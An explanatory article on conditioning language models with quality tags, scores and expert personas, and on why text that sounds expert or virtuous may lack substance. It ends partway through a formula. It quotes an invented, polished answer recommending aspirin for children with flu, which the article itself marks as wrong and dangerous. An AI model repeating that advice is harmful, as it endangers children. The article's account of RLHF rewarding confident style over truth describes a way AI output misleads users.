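# Imitating How Experts and Good People Sound: Surface Markers and Substance in Conditioned Language Models

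## Asking a language model to write like an expert or a good person

A large language model is a program that, given some text, produces text likely to come next. People who want good work from a model often begin by describing a good author. They tell the model that it is a cardiologist, or put a label such as "high quality" before the question. Researchers call this conditioning. The model predicts text that fits the information placed before it. Companies that build chat assistants go further and train their models to answer as an honest and considerate person would. The output tends to sound right, but it may lack the knowledge, judgement and good conduct of the person the model imitates, and reading the output is often not enough to tell.

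### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. They adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next in the text. The result is a base model, which has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper, depending on what usually followed such a question in its training text.

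Predicting text well requires more than knowing how text is usually phrased. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and begins a worked solution. A model that reliably puts high probability on the right digits has to do the multiplication. Likewise, a model has to learn the rules of chess to predict a wide range of chess games.

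A base model also needs an estimate of what kind of document it is in the middle of. *Steerable by Design* (2026) sets this out in miniature, with a training collection that has only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. The probability of the next token is then

$$P(\text{next}) = P(\text{next} \mid \text{Wikipedia})\, P(\text{Wikipedia}) + P(\text{next} \mid \text{Reddit})\, P(\text{Reddit})$$

where each probability takes the text so far as given. The model blends what Wikipedia would put next with what Reddit would put next, and weights each by how likely that source is, given the text so far. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say a slang word has a chance of 1 in 10,000 on Wikipedia and 1 in 100 on Reddit. If the text so far makes Wikipedia 90% likely, the word gets a probability of about 1 in 900. A few chatty sentences that swing the odds to 90% Reddit raise it to about 1 in 110.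 No one asked for slang. The model inferred the source from how the text read, and the new source brought its vocabulary along.

The easiest way to get an assistant out of a base model uses this effect. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Developers now add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, they collect dialogues with good replies and train the model to predict those replies.

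Most then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer and expresses the prediction as a score. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the objective:

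$$\text{objective} = \text{average score} - \beta \times \text{average drift}$$

Training pushes this quantity as high as it can. The score comes from the reward model, and the average runs over many prompts and the main model's answers to them. Drift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how far the main model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drift. The quantity has no separate term for truth, so training favors true answers only to the extent that the people who compared answers tended to prefer true ones.

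### Quality tags, return conditioning and personas

A parent might ask a language model whether a child with flu can have aspirin. Users have three common ways to ask for the answer an expert would give.

One method uses a quality tag, a label that marks training text as good or as coming from a good source. Developers attach the tag to the training text, and the user later repeats it in the prompt, as in "Quality: high. Can a child with flu have aspirin?" The method descends from CTRL, a 2019 model. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), CTRL's developers put "control codes", such as the source domain, in front of each document. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used such codes to mark quality in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer graded each sentence of the training text for offensiveness, or each line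 of Python for breaches of a style guide. Segments that scored above a threshold got a "good" marker and the rest got a "bad" one. When the researchers used the model, they began every text with the "good" marker. Because the bad text stayed in the training data with its label, the model could learn from it without imitating it.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade whole documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. They converted an overall grade into one of five labels, from low to high. Models trained with these labels did better on most of the mathematics and coding tests, so a label can affect more than tone.

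Return conditioning labels behaviour with the score it earned instead of a verdict. Developers train a model on the labelled behaviour, and the user then asks for behaviour that fits a high score, as in "Helpfulness 4, correctness 4. Can a child with flu have aspirin?", where 4 is the top mark. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where the return is the sum of the rewards still to come. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on sequences of returns, situations and actions. They then specified the return they wanted, and the model generated the actions. In one illustration, a walker moves through a network of points and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The model was trained only on random walks, not expert routes, but it produced shortest paths when the researchers conditioned it on the highest possible return.

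That is a clear case for conditioning, since the model did better than the typical demonstrator, the person or process whose behaviour it imitates. It helps that the score depended on the route's actual length, so a long path couldn't earn a high return by looking short.

With text, the score usually comes from another model. *Quark* (2022) describes a loop: generate texts, score them with a reward function, sort them into bands by score, train the model with each text's band as its label, then generate again from the top band. *HelpSteer2* (2024) covers a method named SteerLM, which conditions on several ratings at once, helpfulness and correctness among them, and which supplies the example prompt above. Bayes' rule shows what such a request amounts to:

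$$P(y \mid a, x) \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\; P(y \mid x)$$

The probability of answer $y$, given the question $x$ and a requested rating $a$, is proportional to the probability of $y$ given $x$ alone, times the probability that the rater would give $y$ the rating $a$. So requesting "correctness 4" makes answers that the rater would have marked 4 more likely. How correct those answers are depends on how well the rater judges correctness.

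Most users know the persona best. A persona is the character a model speaks as, with its apparent knowledge, values and voice. The user sets an expert persona by telling the model that it is a specialist, as in "You are a paediatrician with twenty years in practice. Can a child with flu have aspirin?" This method needs no labels in the training data. Like the chatty sentences in the Reddit example, the description makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that paediatricians write. Commercial assistants have a persona even when the user sets none, and Marks and colleagues argue that the assistant is a character that the later stages of training select and refine.

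### What the method might deliver

If a model can predict what a wise and honest person would write, asking it to write as that person might produce wise and honest text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) builds on this idea in examining how to use such models safely. Its basic proposal is to have the model predict the most useful human outputs possible, such as the results of people's research on AI safety.

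The proposal has two advantages. Nobody has to define wisdom, because the training text already contains examples of it and pre-training has pushed the model to learn whatever helps predict them. We also know what human exemplars are like, whereas asking for the output of another AI system could bring in that system's faults.

Anthropic now pursues a version of this for its main product, Claude, more through training than through prompts. *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, that of "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". A commentary in Lawfare describes the document as an attempt to build a person. Anthropic says it uses words like "virtue" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, having been trained on so much human text. In most situations, the company also prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules,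 because it thinks judgement carries over better to unforeseen cases. It acknowledges in the preface that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these ideals.

### What the request can fail to reach

A language model asked to write like an expert can meet the request with text that only sounds like the expert. *Conditioning Predictive Models* illustrates the problem with a camera pointed at a vault. The user wants to condition on a diamond being in the vault, but can only condition on the camera showing one. For a language model, the training text plays the role of the camera. Even a web address attached to a document is just another observation, which somebody could have faked or got wrong.

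*Conditioning Predictive Models* includes a small demonstration on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the model wrote that there was no single solution and continued in generalities. When the heading also included "ARC Technical Report", a reference to an alignment research group, the model wrote that it would present a full solution. The paper describes this as an apparent improvement but acknowledges that no one can tell from the output whether it was the model's best attempt. The printed sample is an introduction that mentions a set of principles and strategies but doesn't give any. The demonstration illustrates the worry but is weak evidence for it, because it has only one sample per heading and the model had already been through RLHF.

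Medical vocabulary and an assured tone appear in most of what doctors write, while any particular fact about aspirin appears on relatively few pages. Training a model to predict every token therefore reinforces the vocabulary and tone much more often than the fact. This suggests that a model may learn to sound like a doctor before it learns what doctors know, though a large model may often learn both.

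### A test for markers and substance

A surface marker is a feature of text that a reader can see without checking anything outside the text, such as a confident tone, jargon, tidy structure or moral vocabulary. Substance is what readers take the marker to indicate, such as true answers, sound judgement, or good conduct when it requires sacrifice. Readers can judge substance only by checking facts, outcomes or behaviour.

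Here are two invented answers to the parent's question. The first is polished: "Aspirin is a well-established first-line antipyretic in paediatric influenza. At weight-adjusted doses it lowers fever by inhibiting prostaglandin synthesis, and its long record makes it suitable for children of all ages." The second is plain: "I don't think so. I believe it can set off Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness, in children with flu. Paracetamol is probably safer, but ask a pharmacist about the dose."

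The polished answer reads much better. It uses the right terminology and correctly explains how aspirin lowers fever, but its advice is wrong and dangerous. Doctors tell parents not to give aspirin to children with flu because of its link to Reye's syndrome, which damages the liver and brain. A paediatrician would spot the error because they already know about this link, but a parent who doesn't know about it couldn't detect the error from the text alone.

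It would be a mistake to distrust an answer because it is polished, since a polished answer can be right and a plain, hesitant one can be wrong. Readers rely on surface markers because, among human authors, fluency in a subject often does go with knowledge of it.

A hedge such as "I think" or "possibly" is a surface marker, and the substance behind it is calibration, the match between how confident a speaker claims to be and how often they are right. A well-calibrated speaker who claims to be 80% sure of each of a hundred things is right about roughly eighty of them. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated. If a model writes "I believe" before every sentence, readers can't use the hedges to tell which sentences to doubt.

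The distinction between surface markers and substance also applies to goodness. An essay on the importance of honesty displays moral vocabulary, but the test of its author's honesty is whether they admit a mistake when doing so would harm them.

The distinction between surface markers and substance is less clear in some cases. Everything needed to check a mathematical proof is on the page, so the marker is that the text looks like a proof, and the check is following the steps. When Korbak and colleagues scored text for insults, they measured nearly everything they cared about, because an insult has its effect when someone reads it. But their score for Python code counted violations of the style guide, and a program can follow the guide and still give the wrong result.

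### Three explanations for one bad answer

Suppose a model in the role of a paediatrician gives the polished answer about aspirin. This could have three different explanations, although critics of language models tend to treat it as a single kind of failure.

The model may not have learned the link to Reye's syndrome, because the link was missing from its training text or too rare there for a model of that size to pick up. In that case, the persona can supply only vocabulary, and rewording the prompt won't help. The remedy is better data or a more capable model.

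Alternatively, the model may have the substance, but the conditioning does not elicit it. Asked directly which drugs bring on Reye's syndrome, the same model names aspirin. Korbak and colleagues give an everyday example from programming, where a model prompted with poor code is likely to continue with poor code, even when the user wants good code. The continuation may be an accurate prediction of what the author of the poor code would write next. The remedy in such cases is to change the prompt or the labels.

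Alternatively, the model may have the substance while training rewards the marker. If the people who compared answers had never heard of Reye's syndrome, many would have picked the polished text. The reward model would then learn to score such text higher, and RLHF would push the main model towards it, even if the base model had given the plain answer a fair probability. The penalty for drift slows this but does not steer the model towards the truth. A better prompt may sometimes recover the right answer, but the lasting fix is to change who rates the answers and what they can check.

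Researchers can often tell these explanations apart. If the model gives the right answer when the prompt is worded differently, it did not lack the knowledge. Failure under many prompts doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, though, because another prompt might still work. If right answers were common before RLHF and rarer after it, the reward may be the cause, and researchers can check whether the reward model scores the wrong answer above the right one.

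## What the written record keeps of experts and good people

A model can learn that aspirin endangers a child with flu because doctors have often written about Reye's syndrome. It also has to learn about doctors themselves, and about experts and good people generally, from text, and in much of that text people are presenting themselves. Suppose a columnist predicts in March that a government will fall by Christmas. Her column goes online with her job title, her reasons and her confident tone. If the government survives, she may never mention the prediction again. To find out how good her judgement is, a reader has to find the column and check it against what happened. Few readers do this, and even fewer publish what they find.

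Conduct is harder to find. An essay on generosity adds a few thousand words to public text, but a donation is recorded in a bank statement that nobody else reads. Public text probably records what people do less fully than what they say about themselves. To find out how far people's conduct differs from what they say, researchers have had to collect records of conduct themselves.

### Keeping score on political experts

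The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' political forecasts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he tracked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for twenty years, and had analysed more than 82,000 predictions when the study ended in 2003. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* explains that the experts split ten points among three possible outcomes. A question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), a Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, gives a total of some 28,000 predictions, which is about what 82,000 comes to if each set of three ratings counts as one prediction.

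Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. He needed both because someone who gives each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance will be perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them happens each time, but the forecasts will be useless. Tetlock's dart-throwing chimpanzee represents this kind of guessing. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than the chimpanzee, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same.

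The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events they were 90% confident of happened about 70% of the time. A book review on Iowa City Public Library's catalogue page *Superforecasting* reports that about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their sure things didn't.

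Tetlock and Gardner attribute the difference between better and worse forecasters to style of thinking. Qualifications, politics and access to classified information did not separate the better from the worse. The more accurate experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, drew on many sources and readily said "maybe". The less accurate ones, his hedgehogs, applied one big idea everywhere and were much more likely to call something certain or impossible. Hedgehogs were also more inclined to say "moreover", and foxes "however". This difference in vocabulary is a surface marker that tracks substance, and a reader could have used it without knowing the outcomes. It would have been a modest clue, since the two groups overlapped and even the foxes only sometimes beat the simple rules.

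In *The Problem with Punditry*, Tetlock argues that editors and producers tend to favour experts who claim more than they know. Optimists in his study gave a 65% chance to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. They rarely suffered for their overconfidence. Hedgehogs, he writes, make more mistakes, "but they pile up more hits on Google". Louis Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues in his New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, in a passage that HKO reposted in *from The New Yorker, EVERYBODY’S AN EXPERT by Louis Menand*.

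The Google hits matter for language models because developers gather much of their training text from the web. If Tetlock is right about who gets published, models are trained on more text from confident pundits than from careful ones. But he didn't measure any training set, so we can't infer a ratio from his remark.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out the easy questions. The study used only questions that experts would not find dumb, which excluded matters on which a field already agrees. Caplan therefore takes it to show that experts overreach on controversial questions, not that their core findings are unreliable. That seems right, and it limits the worry mostly to contested areas, where experts know much less but write just as fluently. Medical writing about Reye's syndrome, for example, is mostly consistent and accurate, so a model that predicts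 it well will mostly predict true statements.

### Medical jargon outside the clinic

People without an expert's knowledge can also adopt an expert's manner. In *Visual Authority and the Rhetoric of Health Misinformation*, Zarei, Christensen and colleagues (2025) examined 152 health videos on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. They started with influencers named in a 2021 report on prominent spreaders of disinformation, found more through the platforms' recommendations, and kept accounts with over 100,000 followers. An AI model labelled each video on 26 features, and the researchers checked 30 videos by hand.

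Medical jargon appeared in 89% of the videos and a confident presenter in 83%. One video had a clinical setting. About half referred to scientific studies, and those videos were more likely than the rest to use fear or urgency (51% compared with 22%) and to include a sales pitch or link (56% compared with 37%). Presenters who claimed a professional title were also more likely than those who did not to mention conspiracies (22% compared with 3%).

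These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Zarei and colleagues studied how presenters package credibility and did not check each claim, so some of the advice may be sound. They also had no comparison group. Good doctors use medical jargon too, perhaps also in 89% of their videos, in which case jargon would not help a viewer tell them apart from the presenters in the study. The study does show that people whom watchdogs single out for misinformation can easily produce the vocabulary, citations and assured manner of an expert. A transcript would preserve all of these but give few signs of whether the supplement works.

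### What ethics professors endorse and what they do

The closest equivalent to Tetlock's scorekeeping for virtue comes from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who asked whether ethics professors behave better than other professors. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), they surveyed 980 professors in five American states and got 573 replies, from ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments. Respondents first rated actions on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own behavior. To get independent evidence about some of these actions, the researchers looked up voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association, and over most of a year they sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students.

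Two of the topics show how the groups compared as the questions moved from principle to practice:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate regularly eating mammals' meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Report eating none in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Report eating it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rate not consistently answering student emails as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
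| Claim to answer at least 95% of student emails | 82% | 83% | 87% |
| Average replies to three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists and professors outside philosophy differ by 41 percentage points in their stated principles about eating meat. The gap shrinks to 14 points when they describe their usual habits, and to 8 when they have to recall one particular dinner, which is harder to distort. Even the dinner answers are self-reports, but the emails allow a direct check, and the professors' claims about answering them were nearly worthless. Among 122 who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three test messages, 31% answered all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they knew, which may excuse part of the discrepancy.

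Schwitzgebel and Rust counted suspicious survey answers, such as claiming to belong to the Association but not appearing on its membership list. Philosophers who gave two or more suspicious answers rated lying on surveys as morally worse than other philosophers did. The difference was small, as was the subgroup, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if condemning dishonesty were a sign of honesty.

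Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, pooled seventeen measures, from missing library books and unpaid conference fees to slammed doors. Ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time on average, and other philosophers 31.0%. Some of the norms are debatable, and all the measures were easy to count, so they might miss real differences in, say, how gently people speak to their children. The result shows only that years of expert moral writing aren't a sign that someone behaves better than their colleagues, not that ethicists behave badly.

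At the time, all the research came from this one group. FORRT's *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, an entry in an atlas of replications, now lists a 2019 study by Schönegger and Wagner in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on most issues. Meat was an exception, where ethicists held stricter views and reported living by them. FORRT classes the outcome as mixed.

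### When stated values and conduct agree

Moral language is sometimes connected to behavior. At philosophy conferences, 3% of the people in sessions on environmental ethics left trash behind, compared with 12% in other sessions. This finding rests on only 67 people, and Schwitzgebel and Rust treat it with caution because they tested so many measures.

In the survey of professors, too, stated values matched behaviour to some extent. Of the professors who rated eating meat as bad, 27% reported having eaten it the previous evening, against 47% of the others. Ethicists who believed more strongly in a duty to vote tended to vote more often, according to state records, with a correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For professors outside philosophy the correlation was 0.01. For charity, however, the link between how much people thought a typical professor should give and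 how much they reported giving was strongest outside philosophy, at 0.62, and weakest among ethicists, at 0.33. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined all their measures, the correlation between attitude and behaviour was only about 0.2 in every group, so a person's stated values are a weak guide to what they do.

### Documents that include the outcome

Schwitzgebel and Rust got much of their evidence on conduct from documents such as voter files, library catalogues and lists of who had paid a fee. So conduct does leave a written record, but it tends to be separate from the essays in which people explain their values, often under an identifier that nobody has linked to the essay's author.

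Some kinds of writing record both what people claimed and what happened. A medical case report usually gives the diagnosis, the treatment and the outcome. A newspaper correction names the claim and the error. The history of a software project might show a programmer's confident note that a change fixes a bug, and then another programmer removing the change two days later because the bug came back. Court files can include both a director's testimony about his honesty and his bank transfers. None of these is a fair sample, since doctors write up unusual cases and most small dishonesties never reach a court. Still, anyone who reads enough of these records will learn which kinds of claim tend to hold up.

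Tetlock and Gardner count weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied, which they attribute to forecasters making explicit predictions and soon finding out whether they were right. An archive that paired forecasts with the weather that followed would record the forecasters' judgement as well as their style.

### What an imitator has to predict

Knowledge of somebody's conduct helps a model predict their text only where it changes what that text is likely to be. Where it changes nothing,

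$$P(\text{next words} \mid \text{text so far},\ \text{conduct}) = P(\text{next words} \mid \text{text so far})$$

and a model that has worked out how the author behaves predicts no better than one that hasn't. An ethicist's article on charity comes close to this case. Its next paragraph depends on the argument so far and on the conventions of the journal, and hardly at all on what the author gave last year.

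The same holds for the columnist and her doomed government, except that any real insight she had could have shaped her sentences, while the outcome came too late to do so. If she is a fox, some of that insight may show in how she uses "however". A model that learns to write "however" in the right places has learned a habit of careful forecasters, but it may not have learned to weigh the evidence that led them to write it.

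In a software project's history, whether the next entry removes a change depends on whether the change worked, so a model that can judge code will predict that entry better than one that only knows how programmers write. The same training data can therefore push a model towards judgement in some fields and towards imitating how experts sound in others.

Even when a model has learned the substance, a prompt can call for text that leaves it out. Tetlock's findings are on the web, and a model may well be able to report that famous, confident pundits make poor forecasters. If told to write as a famous pundit, it could still produce a confident forecast, because a famous pundit would publish one.

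## What a quality label or a high score selects

If developers trained a model on text tagged for quality, a user who wants a good forecast rather than a famous pundit's can put the tag for good text in the prompt. The model will then imitate the text that the labeller tagged as good. The user may get some of the forecasters' judgement if the labeller chose forecasts that came true, but will probably get a forecast like the pundit's if the labeller chose ones that read well.

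### Two labellers and a thousand texts

As with a requested rating, Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of a tag. There are two ways to work out how often a particular text turns up with the tag "good". One is to multiply the frequency of the text by the chance that the labeller tags it. The other is to multiply the frequency of the tag by the share of tagged writing that this text makes up. Both give the same number, so

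$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{text})}{P(\text{good})}$$

A model that sees the tag before the text during training learns to approximate $P(\text{text} \mid \text{good})$, which by Bayes' rule equals $P(\text{good} \mid \text{text})\,P(\text{text}) / P(\text{good})$. Since $P(\text{good})$ is the same for every text, the tag changes the odds between two texts only through $P(\text{good} \mid \text{text})$, the probability that the labeller tags a given text as good.

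In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 texts are sound. An authoritative tone appears in 60% of the sound texts and 30% of the unsound ones, so tone is weak evidence of soundness. One labeller judges only style and tags 90% of the authoritative texts and 30% of the others as high quality. Another checks facts and tags 90% of the sound texts and 30% of the unsound ones.

| Kind of text | All texts | Tagged by the style labeller | Tagged by the fact-checker |
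|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and authoritative | 180 | 162 | 162 |
| Sound and plain | 120 | 36 | 108 |
| Unsound and authoritative | 210 | 189 | 63 |
| Unsound and plain | 490 | 147 | 147 |
| Total | 1,000 | 534 | 480 |

Without a tag, 30% of the texts are sound and 39% are authoritative. Conditioning on the style labeller's "good" raises the sound share only to 37%, but the authoritative share to 66%. With the fact-checker's "good", 56% are sound and 47% are authoritative. Both tags make the tone more authoritative, so a developer who checks only tone can't tell which labeller assigned the tag.

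Texts with the style labeller's tag are sound more often only because more of them are authoritative in tone. Tagged or not, 46% of authoritative texts and 20% of plain ones are sound. Even a style labeller who tagged every authoritative text and nothing else would raise the share of sound texts to only 46%. The fact-checker's tag improves soundness within each tone, to 72% among authoritative texts and 42% among plain ones. This suggests testing a tag by comparing equally confident answers written with and without it. If the tagged answers are right no more often, the tag has selected for tone.

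Most real labellers fall somewhere between these two. People respond partly to style because it is quicker to judge than truth, and an automatic scorer responds to whatever its makers could measure.

A tag in the prompt also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The fact-checker is three times as likely to tag a sound text as an unsound one, so her tag triples the odds of a sound text. The style labeller tags 66% of sound texts and 48% of unsound ones, so the style tag multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. If a model has barely encountered Reye's syndrome and gives the right answer about aspirin a chance of 1 in 10,000, tripling the odds raises that chance to only about 3 in 10,000. A tag also can't supply anything that the original author knew but didn't write down.

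We should therefore expect a quality tag to select for substance when the labeller based it on truth or results and the model was able to learn the skill behind them.

### Tags from automatic scorers

Korbak and colleagues tested their tags for offensive text and untidy Python by training small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and scoring 4,096 samples from each. The toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is rude or abusive. It averaged 0.0141 for a model trained without tags and 0.0011 for one trained with tags and given the "good" marker.

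They also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke offensive replies. After ten rounds, the tagged model still scored up to ten times lower than the untagged one, but the attacks kept getting more effective, with no sign of levelling off.

The same classifier set the tags and graded these samples, so the result is good evidence that a model learns what its labeller responded to, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the classifier.

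HumanEval, a set of programming problems that researchers grade by running the solutions, provided an independent check on the code. When asked for tidy code, the model trained with style tags wrote tidier code than an untagged model but solved fewer of the problems. If good programmers tend to be tidy, Bayes' rule would predict a small improvement, so the tags probably hurt performance in some other way. Such a small model may have lost capacity to the markers between lines, but we can't tell from this experiment.

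Cui and colleagues' labels, which reflected accuracy as well as style, raised most test scores, as expected. But a single overall grade combines several qualities, so the improvement can't be traced to accuracy specifically.

### Web addresses as tags

Developers can also label text by its source, which requires no judgement of quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues placed each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained without the domains averaged 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

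They then tested the model with two different web addresses in front of the questions. One belonged to 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and the other to Fact Monster, a trivia site. The model's parameters and the questions stayed the same.

| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 43.2% |
| 4chan | 53.6% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
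| Fact Monster | 60.9% | 52.4% | 45.7% |

These are percentages of right answers, so the address affected accuracy as well as tone. The model had knowledge that it didn't fully use until the prompt resembled a page from a trivia site.

The model may have learned that trivia sites tend to be right, or only that they consist of short questions with short answers. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the gain, because the prompt here contained no sample questions, which left the address as the main sign that the text was a quiz. When Gao and colleagues gave the model five solved examples first, addresses invented to suit each test added only half a point on average. Each test used 1,000 questions, so the differences of a point or two between 4chan and no address could easily be noise.

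The benefit during training did not depend on what the addresses meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average was again 56.7%. Short topic labels written by another model gave 56.6%, and keeping only the last part of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%. Marking which documents belong together was apparently enough. Gao and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, but suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources or may simply better organise what it learns.

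Training with source labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are absent. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses in place until the end of training, the model averaged only 50.3% on tests that had no address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a similar effect in artificial languages generated from formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, and matched ordinary models only when the prompt was longer. A model that always gets a label has less training than an ordinary model in inferring the kind of text from its opening words.

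### Source names and what a model stores

Tagging the training text can help a model acquire knowledge, while a tag in the prompt can only draw on knowledge the model already has. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave facts such as a birth date, university and employer, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored per parameter.

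In one mixed training set, one-eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, and the model saw each useful fact 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or never. The model stored one-twentieth as much useful information as it did when trained on the useful biographies alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token in front of every useful biography. At 100 exposures, this cut the loss in stored knowledge from a factor of twenty to a factor of two. At 300 exposures, a model with the token stored as much as a model trained without junk did at 100. Without the token, a model given 300 exposures still stored only a third as much. The model learned from the training text alone that what followed the token was worth storing.

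Allen-Zhu and Li compare their token to adding Wikipedia's web address to the start of each of its paragraphs. The comparison holds for storage, but the experiment did not involve truth, because all the people were invented and the useful biographies differed from the junk in how often they recurred. A falsehood copied by thousands of sites would presumably have counted as useful too.

### Learning which source to believe

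Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested a separate question: whether a model can learn that a source is truthful. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of line. Some lines began with one of two tags and stated who an alias was, for example that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). The answers always agreed with the definitions under one tag and always contradicted those under the other. Both tags were random six-character strings, so the model could learn their meaning only from this pattern.

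In a further round of training, the model read definitions of new aliases, some under each tag, but saw no questions about them. When tested afterward, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb more from a source whose earlier statements had been reliable. The difference was small but held across twenty repetitions with fresh aliases and tags.

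The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When a tag gave no information about truth, the model ignored it and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on this fit. It took up false definitions from the mostly reliable source more readily than true ones from the mostly unreliable source, even though the answers in its training text contradicted the false ones. A source's good reputation can therefore make a model more likely to absorb that source's mistakes.

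This is the clearest case here of a tag that was useful only because it tracked truth, but it comes from toy data. The effect became noticeable only in models with about a billion parameters or more. But when asked to name the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions under a brand-new tag than on those under the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why.

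### High scores and good luck

In return conditioning, the score can be a real result, such as money won. Nobody can raise that kind of score by writing well, but they can get a high one through luck.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the effect of requesting a particular return as

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}, \text{return}) = P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}) \times \frac{P(\text{return} \mid \text{situation}, \text{action})}{P(\text{return} \mid \text{situation})}$$

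Bayes' rule applies here too, except that the return comes from the world instead of a labeller. The model starts from how often the demonstrators chose an action, then gives it more weight the more often that choice ended in the requested return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula and describes it as favouring the actions that led to the target. The weight does not depend on what happened when an action missed the target, even if the result was disastrous.

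A small gamble shows the consequence. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with three choices, which the demonstrators picked equally often. The safe choice always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the other gamble never pays exactly 1. Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Of the training games that paid 1, two-thirds came from the safe choice and one-third from lucky gambles, so the model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

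$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The user could have received 1 every time but instead loses money on average. More training data won't help, because the proportions stay the same.

When skill is rare, luck accounts for an even larger share of successes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an abstract example, restated here with invented investment tips. Suppose 10% of published tips come from careful analysis and pay off 90% of the time, while the other 90% are guesses and pay off 10% of the time. Then 9% of all tips are successful analysis and another 9% are successful guesses. A model asked for successful tips will guess half the time, so its tips will pay off 50% of the time. That is much better than the 18% average for published tips, but well short of the 90% for careful analysis.

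### When a requested return is achievable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the request:

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

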